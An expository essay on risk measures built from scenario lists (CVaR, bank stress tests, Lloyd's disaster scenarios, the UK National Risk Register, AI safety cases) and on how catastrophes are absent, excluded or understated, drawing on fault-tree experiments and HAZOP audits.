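# Risk measures built on listed scenarios, and the catastrophes they omit

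## What these measures are and what can be missing from them

Banks, engineers and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence often judge an extreme risk by listing what could go wrong, working out the loss or harm in each case, and drawing a number or a verdict from the results. Each described course of events is a scenario, and the finite set of scenarios is the scenario list. A list may contain anything from a single imagined recession to ten thousand simulated market days.

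A bakery has €100,000 in reserve. Its owner considers three bad events for the coming year: the main oven breaks (a loss of €20,000), flour doubles in price (€40,000), or the largest customer leaves (€70,000). The reserve covers any one of them, so the bakery passes the check. In the spring, a contaminated batch makes people ill, the recall and claims come to €300,000, and the bakery closes. The owner's arithmetic was correct, and all three loss figures may have been right. The contamination was an unlisted catastrophe, meaning a very harmful event that no scenario on the list represents. Because it was not represented, it could not affect the result of the check, however likely it was.

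### The basic terms

A risk measure is a rule that turns the possible losses of a position (a holding of assets or debts) or system into one number, often an amount of money. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe a position by its outcome in each of a set of possible scenarios, and define its risk as the money that someone would have to add to make the position acceptable. Reducing many outcomes to one number loses much of the information about them. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought a single number was not enough to describe risk and preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage.

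Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a position has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. Suppose the baker pictures a hundred equally likely versions of next year. Nothing goes wrong in 90 of them, the oven breaks in five, flour doubles in price in three and the customer leaves in two. Losses exceed €20,000 in five of the hundred, so the VaR at the 5% level is €20,000. That figure would be the same whether the worst two years cost €70,000 or €7 million.

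Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which many textbooks call expected shortfall, is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The baker's worst five years average €52,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give the worst 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual choices and point out that CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level. CVaR reflects the size of the losses in the worst years, but only in years that somebody has listed. If the baker had replaced one of the 90 quiet years with a year that included the contaminated batch, the CVaR would have been €104,000, more than the reserve.

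In a stress test, analysts calculate how an institution would fare under one or more specified bad scenarios. The baker's original check was a simple stress test, and it needed no probabilities. *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (Tarullo, 2024) compares stress testing with the older way of deciding how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses. Under the older method, a regulator uses mortgage losses from some past period to set a standard requirement for every mortgage. A stress test can instead project a bank's mortgage losses if house prices fell sharply across the whole country, an unusual event that the past period may not include. Tarullo oversaw bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2009 to 2017.

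A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and the reader is supposed to presume the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument. For an AI model, the list of scenarios consists largely of threat models, which are descriptions of how the system could cause or enable serious harm.

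### The working parts they share

A CVaR figure, a stress test and a safety case are built from the same parts, though the first is a number, the second is a projection of a bank's accounts, and the third is a long document.

| Part | CVaR | Stress test | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Past or simulated market outcomes | One or a few economic scenarios | Hazards or threat models |
| Weight or severity | A probability for each outcome | The depth of the recession, the fall in prices | How likely or how harmful each hazard could be |
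| Model | A calculation of the portfolio's loss in each outcome | A projection of the bank's losses and revenues | Tests and reasoning that connect a hazard to harm |
| Combining rule | The average over the worst share | The bank's lowest capital level during the scenario | Every listed hazard must be under control |
| Threshold | A limit that the firm or regulator sets | A minimum capital ratio | A stated level of acceptable risk |

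The upper rows go back at least to Kaplan and Garrick, for whom a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. They defined risk as the resulting set of scenarios with their probabilities and damages. Engineers still work this way. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the same definition for computing the probability and consequences of failure scenarios. The combining rule and the threshold are needed because a table of scenarios does not settle whether to lend, build or release.

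The list behind a CVaR figure is the least obvious of the three, because often nobody writes its entries by hand. Rockafellar and Uryasev define CVaR over a continuous range of possible outcomes and approximate it with a finite sample drawn by a computer. But a person chooses the probability distribution for those draws. If that distribution gives an event no chance, the event will never appear in the sample, however large the sample is and however thorough it looks.

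Entries in the other two methods also hide some variety. Kaplan and Garrick remark that a scenario such as "pipe break" is a category covering many kinds and sizes of break, each with somewhat different damage. An analyst who attaches one figure to "pipe break" has therefore chosen which break to represent.

The same losses can pass or fail depending on the threshold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, defines a capital hurdle rate in its guidance *Stress testing* (2026) as the level of capital that supervisors or others will accept after projected losses. This rate can vary by bank and scenario. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues count an AI system's risk as unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. A threshold this strict requires a very thorough list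 of hazards. If a developer omits a single hazard with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing such an event, that hazard alone puts the system's risk at ten times the threshold, however well the developer has handled the others.

### Absent, excluded and understated

An event is absent from an assessment if nobody thought of it, excluded if somebody thought of it but left it out, and understated if the assessment includes it in too mild a form or models it wrongly.

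Kaplan and Garrick give a good everyday example of an event missing from the list. Some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If you had asked him beforehand whether it was risky to reach in for the mail, he would have said of course not. Even if he had carefully estimated the hazards he knew about, such as a paper cut, he would not have learned about the snake.

A family planning a drive across a desert treats a breakdown as an excluded event if they discuss it, agree that the car has never let them down, and leave the spare water at home. If the car then breaks down, they had imagined the possibility but either misjudged it or made a reasonable judgement and were unlucky. It can be hard to tell afterwards which was the case.

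Understating a scenario is harder to notice than omitting it, because the scenario still appears on the list. Suppose a household prepares for a power cut with candles and a torch, expecting one evening without light, but the power stays off for four days in January. Or suppose it plans for four days but relies on its gas boiler for heat, not realizing that the boiler's pump needs electricity. The first plan underestimates the severity of the power cut, while the second uses a wrong model of its effects. In both cases, anyone reading the list will see "power cut" and may assume the risk has been dealt with.

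A similar division appears in the literature on "black swans", extreme events that take people by surprise. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) separates events that are unknown to everyone, events that others know about but the assessor does not, and events that the assessor judged too improbable to happen. The third kind are excluded events. The first two are both absent, but the difference between them matters in practice because somebody already knew about the second kind. Offshore Norge's *Black swans*, a report for the Norwegian oil industry, likewise counts events that people had ignored or thought unrealistic, along with those they had never thought of. Aven's scheme has no separate category for understatement, and it probably needs one, given how often understatement occurs.

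The three kinds of omission should be kept apart because a remedy for one does little for the others. If somebody else knows about the missing event, the remedy is to consult more and different people, such as outsiders, people in other industries and the night shift. If nobody knows about it, consulting more people will not help, and the remaining option is to hold a reserve that does not depend on guessing the event. Brainstorming is nearly useless for an excluded event, because someone has already considered it and left it out. That person should instead write down why, so that someone else can disagree. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects banks and supervisors to explain and document the exclusion of any material risk from a scenario. A written record is also useful after a disaster, when people may be tempted to claim that nobody could have foreseen a risk they had dismissed.

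When a listed scenario understates the loss, someone has to reopen an entry that looks finished, make it more severe, and check the model against real losses. How severe to make it is partly a matter of convention. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst-case accident, the most harmful that is physically possible regardless of likelihood, from the worst credible accident, the most harmful that the analysts find plausible. The two can be far apart, and analysts tend to find fewer severe accidents plausible in quiet times. In *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision*, which Finance Train reprints, the Basel Committee reviewed the stress tests that banks had run before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. The tests had not produced losses that were large relative to the banks' capital or to the losses that followed. Adding more scenarios that were equally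 mild would not have corrected this, and the committee concluded that the banks should have used more severe ones.

### Omission that someone exploits

The gaps described so far, such as the baker forgetting contamination, did not affect how likely the missing event was. A gap can affect this when someone uses the list to choose what to do, because it can change which option they pick.

Suppose the baker now compares two flour suppliers. One tests every delivery for contamination. The other does no testing but guarantees its price for the year. Choosing the second removes the flour-price scenario and lowers the CVaR from €52,000 to €40,000, so the baker signs the contract, believing the risk has fallen. But the chance of a contaminated batch has risen. Nobody cheated, and the baker may never have thought about contamination. The baker simply chose the option that did best on a list that omitted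 it. An optimizer is any person, firm, algorithm or training process that searches for the option that does best on a given list. The baker is one, and so is the portfolio method of Rockafellar and Uryasev, which finds the holdings with the lowest CVaR.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government assessment of nuclear accidents, objected that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the accidents to worry about are the ones the analysts never thought of. Kaplan and Garrick defended scenario lists against this objection. They agreed that no analysis can list every scenario, but rejected the conclusion that reactors should not be built. The alternatives to reactors also have scenarios that nobody has listed, and a limitation that applies to every option cannot by itself count against one of them.

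This seems right as a reply to the critics, but it supports comparing options by their lists only if the unlisted part is roughly equal for each option, or at least unrelated to how well the option scores. Passive omission may come close enough to meeting that condition. After optimization, however, the winning option is more likely than the rest to owe its score to something the list leaves out, so the comparison is biased toward the options that deserve suspicion. Adding the one missing event helps the baker a lot, but it helps less against an optimizer that can move on to the next gap. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a milder form of the problem in 2019 when he warned, in remarks that Tarullo quotes, that stress tests that do not evolve could become a compliance exercise and make banks and supervisors complacent.

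### Why assessors use lists anyway

Despite these faults, people rely on scenario lists largely because using them requires specific work. In early 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies against an adverse scenario, and supervisors concluded that ten of them would need more capital to stay viable. According to Tarullo, the exercise also showed that many of the country's largest banks needed days to add up how much they could lose if a single important trading partner failed. Nobody had set out to test this, and a general question about whether the banks were sound would probably not have revealed it, but it was worth knowing whether or not the scenario ever came true.

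A common scenario also lets regulators and investors compare results, as they could when all 19 banks faced the same imagined recession. Comparison is difficult when each bank picks its own bad year. A written list is also easier to criticize than an expert's overall impression of safety, because critics can point to a missing entry, a mild assumption or a doubtful model. Buhl and colleagues likewise say that the explicit argument in a safety case helps both the developer and outsiders spot weaknesses in the risk assessment. But they also report a worry that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is so hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

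Finally, past losses are a good guide to common events such as car accidents, but a poor one to extreme events that have happened once or never. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision allows for scenarios that do not rest on past events when the historical data contain no severe crisis or when new vulnerabilities have appeared. There is even less history for catastrophes that AI systems might cause. An assessor who declined to describe scenarios would still have to decide whether a system was safe enough, and would probably rely on a few unstated scenarios that nobody else could dispute.

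## Who writes the scenarios

Making an official scenario list usually involves five steps. Somebody proposes an event, somebody judges whether it is plausible enough to plan for, and an analyst decides how severe to make it. A board or minister then approves the list, and officials revise it every few years or after a disaster. An event can be left out or understated at any step. A department may hesitate to propose an event that it would have to spend money preparing for. People who judge plausibility rely on what has happened during their own careers. Analysts who set the severity often hear from firms that would have to pay for a harsher scenario, but rarely from the people whom a milder one would leave unprotected. The board or minister may have to defend the list in public, and revising it makes results harder to compare from year to year.

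The US Federal Reserve, the Lloyd's insurance market in London and the UK government all take these steps, but they give the decisions to different people.

### The Federal Reserve's recession

The Federal Reserve tests the largest US banks (32 of them in 2026) against an imaginary recession called the severely adverse scenario. The test is meant to help ensure that large banks could keep lending even in a severe recession, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios* (2026). In 2013 the Federal Reserve's Board adopted a public policy on how to write the scenario, which it updated in 2019. In November 2025 the Board proposed revising the policy again in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The 2026 scenario already follows the new guides in that proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank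 Act Stress Test Publications*.

The scenario's writers set the path of the unemployment rate first and fit the other measures to it, because jobs, output and incomes tend to fall together in a recession. The 2013 policy calls for unemployment to rise by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. The writers then use a small model of the US economy to calculate matching figures for output, income and inflation.

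Since 2019, a separate rule for house prices has used their ratio to income per person. That ratio must fall by at least a quarter, or to its low point after the 2007–2009 crisis if that is lower. Share prices had no such formula, so the Board used its judgement to decide how far they would fall. The 2025 proposal would add written guides for more of the variables. The Federal Reserve built its proposed 2026 scenario around a sudden loss of appetite for risk, with large falls in the prices of risky assets. Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) reports that, in the final version, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%.

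Supervisors generally want a scenario that is "severe but plausible". Under the Federal Reserve's policy, a scenario is plausible if it resembles a US recession since the Second World War. That rules out a depression like the 1930s, when about a quarter of American workers had no job. A slump in which inflation and interest rates both rise is also a poor fit, because both typically fell in the post-war recessions. Resemblance to the past is an imperfect test of plausibility. In April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdowns, US unemployment reached 14.8%, well above the 10% peak in that year's scenario.

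The Board's policy allows it to depart from the pattern by adding "salient risks", current conditions that look more dangerous than usual. Banks with large trading operations also face a separate market shock. The shock that the Board proposed for 2026 included fears of persistently high inflation, which the main recession scenario leaves out. A cyberattack that stops a bank's payments, however, enters a recession scenario only through its effects on unemployment, property prices and the other variables in the scenario.

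Since 2020 the test has helped set each bank's stress capital buffer, the capital it must hold above the minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the scenario plus four quarters of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and the dividends come to half a percentage point, the buffer is 3.5%. A harsher recession generally means a larger buffer, so banks have a strong interest in how the Board writes the scenario.

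The Federal Reserve Board invited comments on its 2026 scenarios before finalizing them and received five, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The 2025 proposal would make this consultation annual. Supervisors and their critics disagree about how much banks should see in advance. Comments can catch mistakes, but no bank has a reason to request a recession that would hurt it more.

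### Lloyd's and its disasters

Lloyd's is a marketplace in which groups of investors, called syndicates, insure ships, buildings, satellites and much else. Each syndicate picks its own business, so a single hurricane can cause losses for dozens of them. Lloyd's therefore asks them all to estimate their losses from the same events, which it describes in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*.

Every syndicate must report on the compulsory scenarios, which include a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, a UK flood, terrorism and cyber risks. Lloyd's chooses these because most of the market could lose money in them. Syndicates must report on more specialist events, such as a collision between aircraft, only if the estimated loss passes a threshold. Each syndicate must also define two events of its own that could cause it material losses and that the other scenarios do not capture, such as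 an event that would ruin a few syndicates and leave the rest untouched.

The results affect how much business a syndicate can take on. In *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), Lloyd's caps a syndicate's loss from a scenario at 80% of the sum of its required capital and expected profit before it collects on its own insurance, and at 30% of that sum afterward. A syndicate with £100 million of required capital and £10 million of expected profit could lose up to £88 million in the Florida windstorm before collecting and £33 million after. Lloyd's asks for a realistic forecast of the maximum loss rather than an absolute maximum.

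For syndicates with their own risk models, these caps do not apply to the two events they define themselves. If the caps did apply, a syndicate would have a reason to describe two mild events. The exemption probably makes the descriptions more honest, but it leaves the dangers that a syndicate knows best without a cap and gives Lloyd's less control over what the descriptions reveal. For syndicates that use Lloyd's standard model, self-defined events do count towards the caps.

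The insurers help to write the compulsory scenarios too. Business Wire reported that when Lloyd's introduced three cyber scenarios, a strategy group from the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage syndicates, had been "heavily involved" for 15 months. The analytics company CyberCube designed the scenarios. Syndicates that used its software could also run them on it, according to Intelligent Insurer's *CyberCube unveils new cyber scenarios for Lloyd's market*. CyberCube presumably knew the subject as well as anyone Lloyd's could have asked, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer events that its software could handle.

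Lloyd's began replacing its cyber scenarios in late 2025, after feedback that questioned their relevance. In *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, it asks syndicates to keep reporting on the old scenarios while testing four new ones twice during the year. Running both sets allows Lloyd's to compare the losses and avoids the break in the record that often discourages people from revising a list.

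### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The register contains 95 entries, from flooding and terrorism to disruption of the criminal justice system. For each risk the government writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version after "excluding highly unlikely extremes". Experts then rate its likelihood and impact. They assess likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts, because those threats can change faster.

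The choice of scenarios depends on who decides that an extreme is too unlikely to include. Under earlier government instructions, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, each risk had an owner who defined its worst case, and a central secretariat could challenge that definition. Owners could consult scientists, industry and the intelligence agencies, but the instructions only encouraged them to work with experts. Independent groups reviewed the risks that cut across the most areas. The government has since widened this outside review to include panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities, partly to avoid groupthink.

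The pandemic entry shows what can go wrong. Before Covid-19, the UK had spent years preparing for an influenza pandemic. The Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) examined this planning. NHS Providers (2024), which represents hospital and other health service trusts in England, lists five flaws the Inquiry found. The first is too much reliance on the single scenario of pandemic influenza. Another is that planners focused on coping with a disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. These two flaws are probably related, since someone who expects a fast-moving flu will think about hospital beds before contact tracing.

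The Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns (City AM, *Covid-19 Inquiry*). The flu plan dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when the pandemic came.

Officials relied on influenza because they assumed that a flu plan would overlap considerably with a plan for other diseases that spread through the air, as the Cabinet Office explained in the 2023 register. The government's 2017 register also listed emerging infectious diseases, but in a scenario that would kill up to about 100 people. It did not include a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, so the scenario was closer to being understated than absent. The Inquiry rejected the idea that Covid-19 was a black swan and called the omission a "fundamental error". It thought the government "could and should" have assessed the risk of a new pathogen reaching pandemic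 scale.

The government has since replaced influenza with a more generic pandemic. The 2026 register puts the chance of one at 5–25% over five years and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended moving away from single worst cases and assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk. Most entries in the register still centre on one worst case, although it includes eight linked scenarios and the government also prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. The pandemic entry doesn't name a pathogen, but it is still a single case with one infection rate, and a disease that spread slowly and killed a third of those infected would call for quite different preparations.

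### Why the same gaps recur

Curators tend to add the disaster that has just happened. The 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure" that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and a power-cut entry that draws on the 2025 outages in Spain and Portugal. The Federal Reserve's house-price rule uses the low point after the last great housing crash as a benchmark. A register that ignored the IT outage would be worse, but recent events come with data, public attention and officials who remember them. An event that has never happened has none of these, so it is harder to get it discussed in the same limited meeting time.

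Omissions made because an event is politically awkward are harder to document, since an event that someone quietly strikes off the list leaves little trace. A central bank, for example, might avoid publishing a scenario in which its own government defaults, because it would face questions about whether it expected this to happen. The UK government acknowledges that it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas in its public risk register, but those risks may still be in the classified assessment.

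Outsiders can also ask for risks to be added. *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026) describes a letter in which Berry and three other members of parliament asked for the register to include risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty". The register published three months later had new entries on digital failure and data infrastructure. The government's guide discusses these in terms of outages and attacks, and does not discuss who controls the technology. The government may have been uncomfortable naming allies and suppliers, or it may just have found it difficult to turn dependence into a single event with a date. The public documents do not show which.

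A third source of gaps is curators' reliance on the firms they assess. A bank knows its own loans better than the Federal Reserve does, and an insurer has handled claims that Lloyd's staff have only read about. Much of what these firms contribute improves the scenarios, but they are less likely to mention a danger that nobody has asked about, particularly if raising it would cost them money. Gaps can arise without anyone lying if each firm comments on the entries that affect it and nobody argues for adding the missing ones.

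A scenario can stall if nobody knows how to estimate its losses, even when everybody takes the event seriously. In January 2026 a panel of insurers reviewed two new scenarios for Lloyd's, a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" in credit markets. The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026) notes that it was hard to classify industries consistently. If one syndicate files a chip factory under electronics and another under manufacturing, Lloyd's cannot add up the market's losses. Work on the scenarios continued, but a less patient curator might well have dropped them and kept the windstorms, for which good models exist.

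A risk can be left off the list because no department owns it, just as it can be because no one has a model of it. If each entry needs a department to define and maintain it, a risk that falls between two departments may have no one to argue for including it, and a risk that affects every department may be assigned to one that sees only its own part. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK stop putting a single department in charge of preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system, and give the lead to the Cabinet Office at the centre of government. That would help with risks that cross departments, but not with a risk that the Cabinet Office itself overlooked.

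### Choosing scenarios for what they reveal

The curators discussed so far picked events because they might happen and would do harm. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2023) instead describes a regulator who does not know how vulnerable each bank is to various dangers and picks scenarios to find out.

In their model, a scenario is a set of movements in *J* risk factors, such as unemployment or house prices. Write *s*₁ for the movement in the first factor and *x*₁ for how much the bank loses per unit of that movement. The bank's total loss *y* is then

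*y* = *x*₁*s*₁ + *x*₂*s*₂ + … + *x*ⱼ*s*ⱼ

The regulator chooses the *s* values and the bank reports *y*. The regulator then improves her estimates of the unknown *x* values with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates as new measurements come in. She can then require more capital across the board or order a particular bank to cut a particular exposure. Both are costly, so she benefits from better information.

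Suppose the regulator cannot tell whether a bank's main risk lies in home loans or office loans. In an ordinary recession scenario, house prices fall by 30% and office prices by 40%, and the bank reports a loss of $10 billion. Either kind of loan could account for it. She then asks about a 40% fall in office prices with house prices steady, and the bank reports a loss of $8 billion, so she knows that office loans account for most of the loss. The second scenario is milder than the recession and may be less likely too, since the two markets often fall together, but she learned more from it. If she had instead doubled every fall in the recession scenario, the reported loss would have doubled to $20 billion and she would have learned nothing about its source.

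The best scenario also depends on what the regulator already believes. She gains little by asking about an exposure that is almost certainly tiny, or about one so large that she will order a cut whatever the bank replies, so the best scenario puts the most weight on factors to which she expects a moderate exposure. It also puts extra weight on factors whose exposures tend to move together, within a bank or across banks, because an answer about one is evidence about the others.

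Parlatore and Philippon fitted the model to US data and found that the extra information helped little in setting general capital requirements. A simple rule based on the average bad state of the economy did almost as well. The information was much more useful when the regulator could target particular exposures, with a benefit of the same order as a 10% cut in the cost of bank capital. This partly justifies the Federal Reserve's use of a familiar recession scenario, since its purpose is largely to set capital requirements. A supervisor looking for hidden concentrations of risk should use less familiar scenarios.

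The regulator's job is easier in the model than in reality. The model's banks answer truthfully and can "only lie by omission". Their losses rise in proportion to the shock, whereas real borrowers may keep paying through a 20% fall in house prices and default in large numbers after a 40% fall, so a severe scenario can reveal something that a mild one does not. The regulator also needs some prior belief about each factor before she can decide how much weight to give it. The model can help her choose which known danger to ask about, but it includes no *x* or *s* for a danger she has never thought of.

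### One curator or many

Supporters of having an official body write the scenarios argue that it is independent, since the Federal Reserve does not earn less when it writes a harsher recession, and that a common scenario makes banks' results comparable. But an event left out of a common scenario is left out for every bank. US rules also require the largest banks to run their own stress tests, but these must use the Federal Reserve's scenarios, so they bring in different models but no new events. In the UK, a single influenza scenario shaped the whole country's preparations.

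When several groups write scenarios, they are less likely to all overlook the same catastrophe. The UK has a separate *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025), with its own reasonable worst cases for health emergencies. In May 2026, the insurance regulator tested firms with a live exercise. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) says the exercise released the scenario in stages and was more like a fire drill than a check of the firms' models. Lloyd's also pools the emerging risks that syndicates name in their own assessments, according to the Association's *Risk, Sustainability and Climate Risk Update, Q3 2026* (2026).

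This variety takes time and makes results harder to compare, and a syndicate that defines its own events may pick mild ones. The scenarios may also vary less than they appear to if every firm takes advice from the same trade association and buys software from the same few vendors. A good idea on one list may not reach another. Lloyd's publishes research scenarios on low-probability shocks to whole economies, but its *Research methodology* specifies that they do not "replace or inform" the mandatory ones.

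Lloyd's two self-defined events are a sensible compromise, because they keep the common list and let each syndicate record events that the list omits. For 2027 Lloyd's will also require syndicates to name these events on a standard form. It wants the information mainly for its own oversight calculations, but if twenty syndicates independently named the same event, Lloyd's would also have a good reason to make that event compulsory.

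## How much a scenario list leaves out

Nobody can directly count the scenarios missing from a list, because anyone who could name them would add them. Some researchers have instead removed entries from lists to see whether readers notice. Others have checked old lists after an accident to see whether the cause was listed.

### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches out into its possible causes. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), gave people a tree for a car that will not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

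Two more groups of students saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". The instructions told them that the named categories probably did not cover everything. A student who allowed for the missing branches should have added their share to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to all other problems. Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14.0%.

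The researchers repeated the experiment with professional garage mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports both sets of results.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
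| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people to what the tree left out. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree, and they still failed to allow for more than half of what was missing.

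Students assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches still shown. They attributed 26.4% of failures to the battery when they saw the full tree and 43.2% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. Omitting branches can therefore lower someone's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it among causes. People also thought a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two separate branches.

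The "share it should have had" comes from the judgements of people who saw the full tree, and repair records might give a different figure. The experiment measures whether people are consistent across two versions of a list, which is easier to test than whether they are right. The task was also fairly easy, because participants had presumably all heard of ignition trouble and only needed to remember it, which they could not have done with a hazard that was new to them.

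### Why "other" gets too little

The simplest explanation is that missing causes don't come to mind, which psychologists call a problem of availability. Two other possible explanations are less worrying. Readers may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes, in which case a low figure for "other" is sensible. Or they may think of a missing cause but count it under the wrong branch. Someone who sees no ignition branch, for example, might assign worn spark plugs to the engine.

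Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all of these explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and observed separately how people came up with causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability explained much of the error, and ambiguous categories added to it. Credibility explained none of it, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should look like.

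A warning at the front of a risk report that its list is incomplete probably does little good. Such a warning might correct readers if they were simply trusting the tree's designer, but the instructions in the original experiment already contained one. Readers would need time and help to think of particular things that are missing.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Write *s*(*H*) for the support for a hypothesis *H*, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it, and *s*(*A*) for the support for the alternative. The judged probability of *H* is then

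*P*(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) / [*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)]

Describing a hypothesis in more detail usually increases its support. Suppose the listed causes of a failure have a support of 50, and the unlisted ones have a support of 30 when spelled out but only 10 when grouped as "other". A person who reads the detailed version gives the unlisted causes a probability of 30/80, or 37.5%. A person who sees the same causes only as "other" gives them 10/60, or about 17%.

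*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which people's probabilities for two options that covered all the possibilities could add up to more or less than 100%. Support theory doesn't fit these results, because it implies a total of exactly 100%. Since the error can go in either direction, an assessor can't correct an "other" category by multiplying it by a standard factor.

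Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an expert who declares a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of similar trees and what they typically left out. To build up such memories, the expert needs many past cases and some way of learning what was missed in each. A garage mechanic usually learns within a day why a car would not start, but an engineer who reviews a chemical plant may not learn what the review missed until a major accident decades later, and may have changed jobs by then.

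### Searching a plant for hazards

Engineers list scenarios more systematically for chemical plants and refineries. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, a team goes through the plant's design piece by piece, looking for ways its operation could depart from what the designers intended. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) describes this as probably the most widely used technique for finding hazards in the process industry. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s.

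The team first divides the plant into sections, or nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel. According to Primatech, a process safety company, the team then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, one combination is "no flow". Team members might suggest that the pump has failed or that a fitter has left a valve shut. The team works out what would follow (the reactor overheats), notes the existing safeguards (a temperature alarm) and decides whether to recommend another. It repeats this for "less flow" and the other combinations at every node, and each chain from cause to consequence is a scenario.

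The guide words make the team consider a loss of cooling water, but they do not supply its causes. If nobody thinks of a shut valve, it won't go on the list. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, write that brainstorming is so tiring that teams are usually advised to do only half a day at a time, and that the method has long been weak on human error and organizational failures. They also note that many accidents have followed scenarios that no one thought of in the earlier analysis.

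### What the audits found

To measure what a HAZOP has missed, an auditor must compare it with something else. Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared the findings of separate teams that had analysed the same object, and checked HAZOP against other methods and actual accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarizes the results. HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that it was designed to look for and that turned up somewhere in the experiment, and 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. A single team found every hazard the teams had found between them in only one of three studies. The share found fell as low as 50% when Suokas counted the events and lasting conditions that can lead to an accident.

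Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether HAZOP or three other methods would have found it in a plant-wide analysis. They judged that 55% of the factors would have been found. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the plant were particularly hard to find.

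Those figures cover four methods together and describe studies that the assessors only imagined. Someone who already knows how an accident happened may find it hard to believe that a competent team would have missed the cause, in which case 55% is too high.

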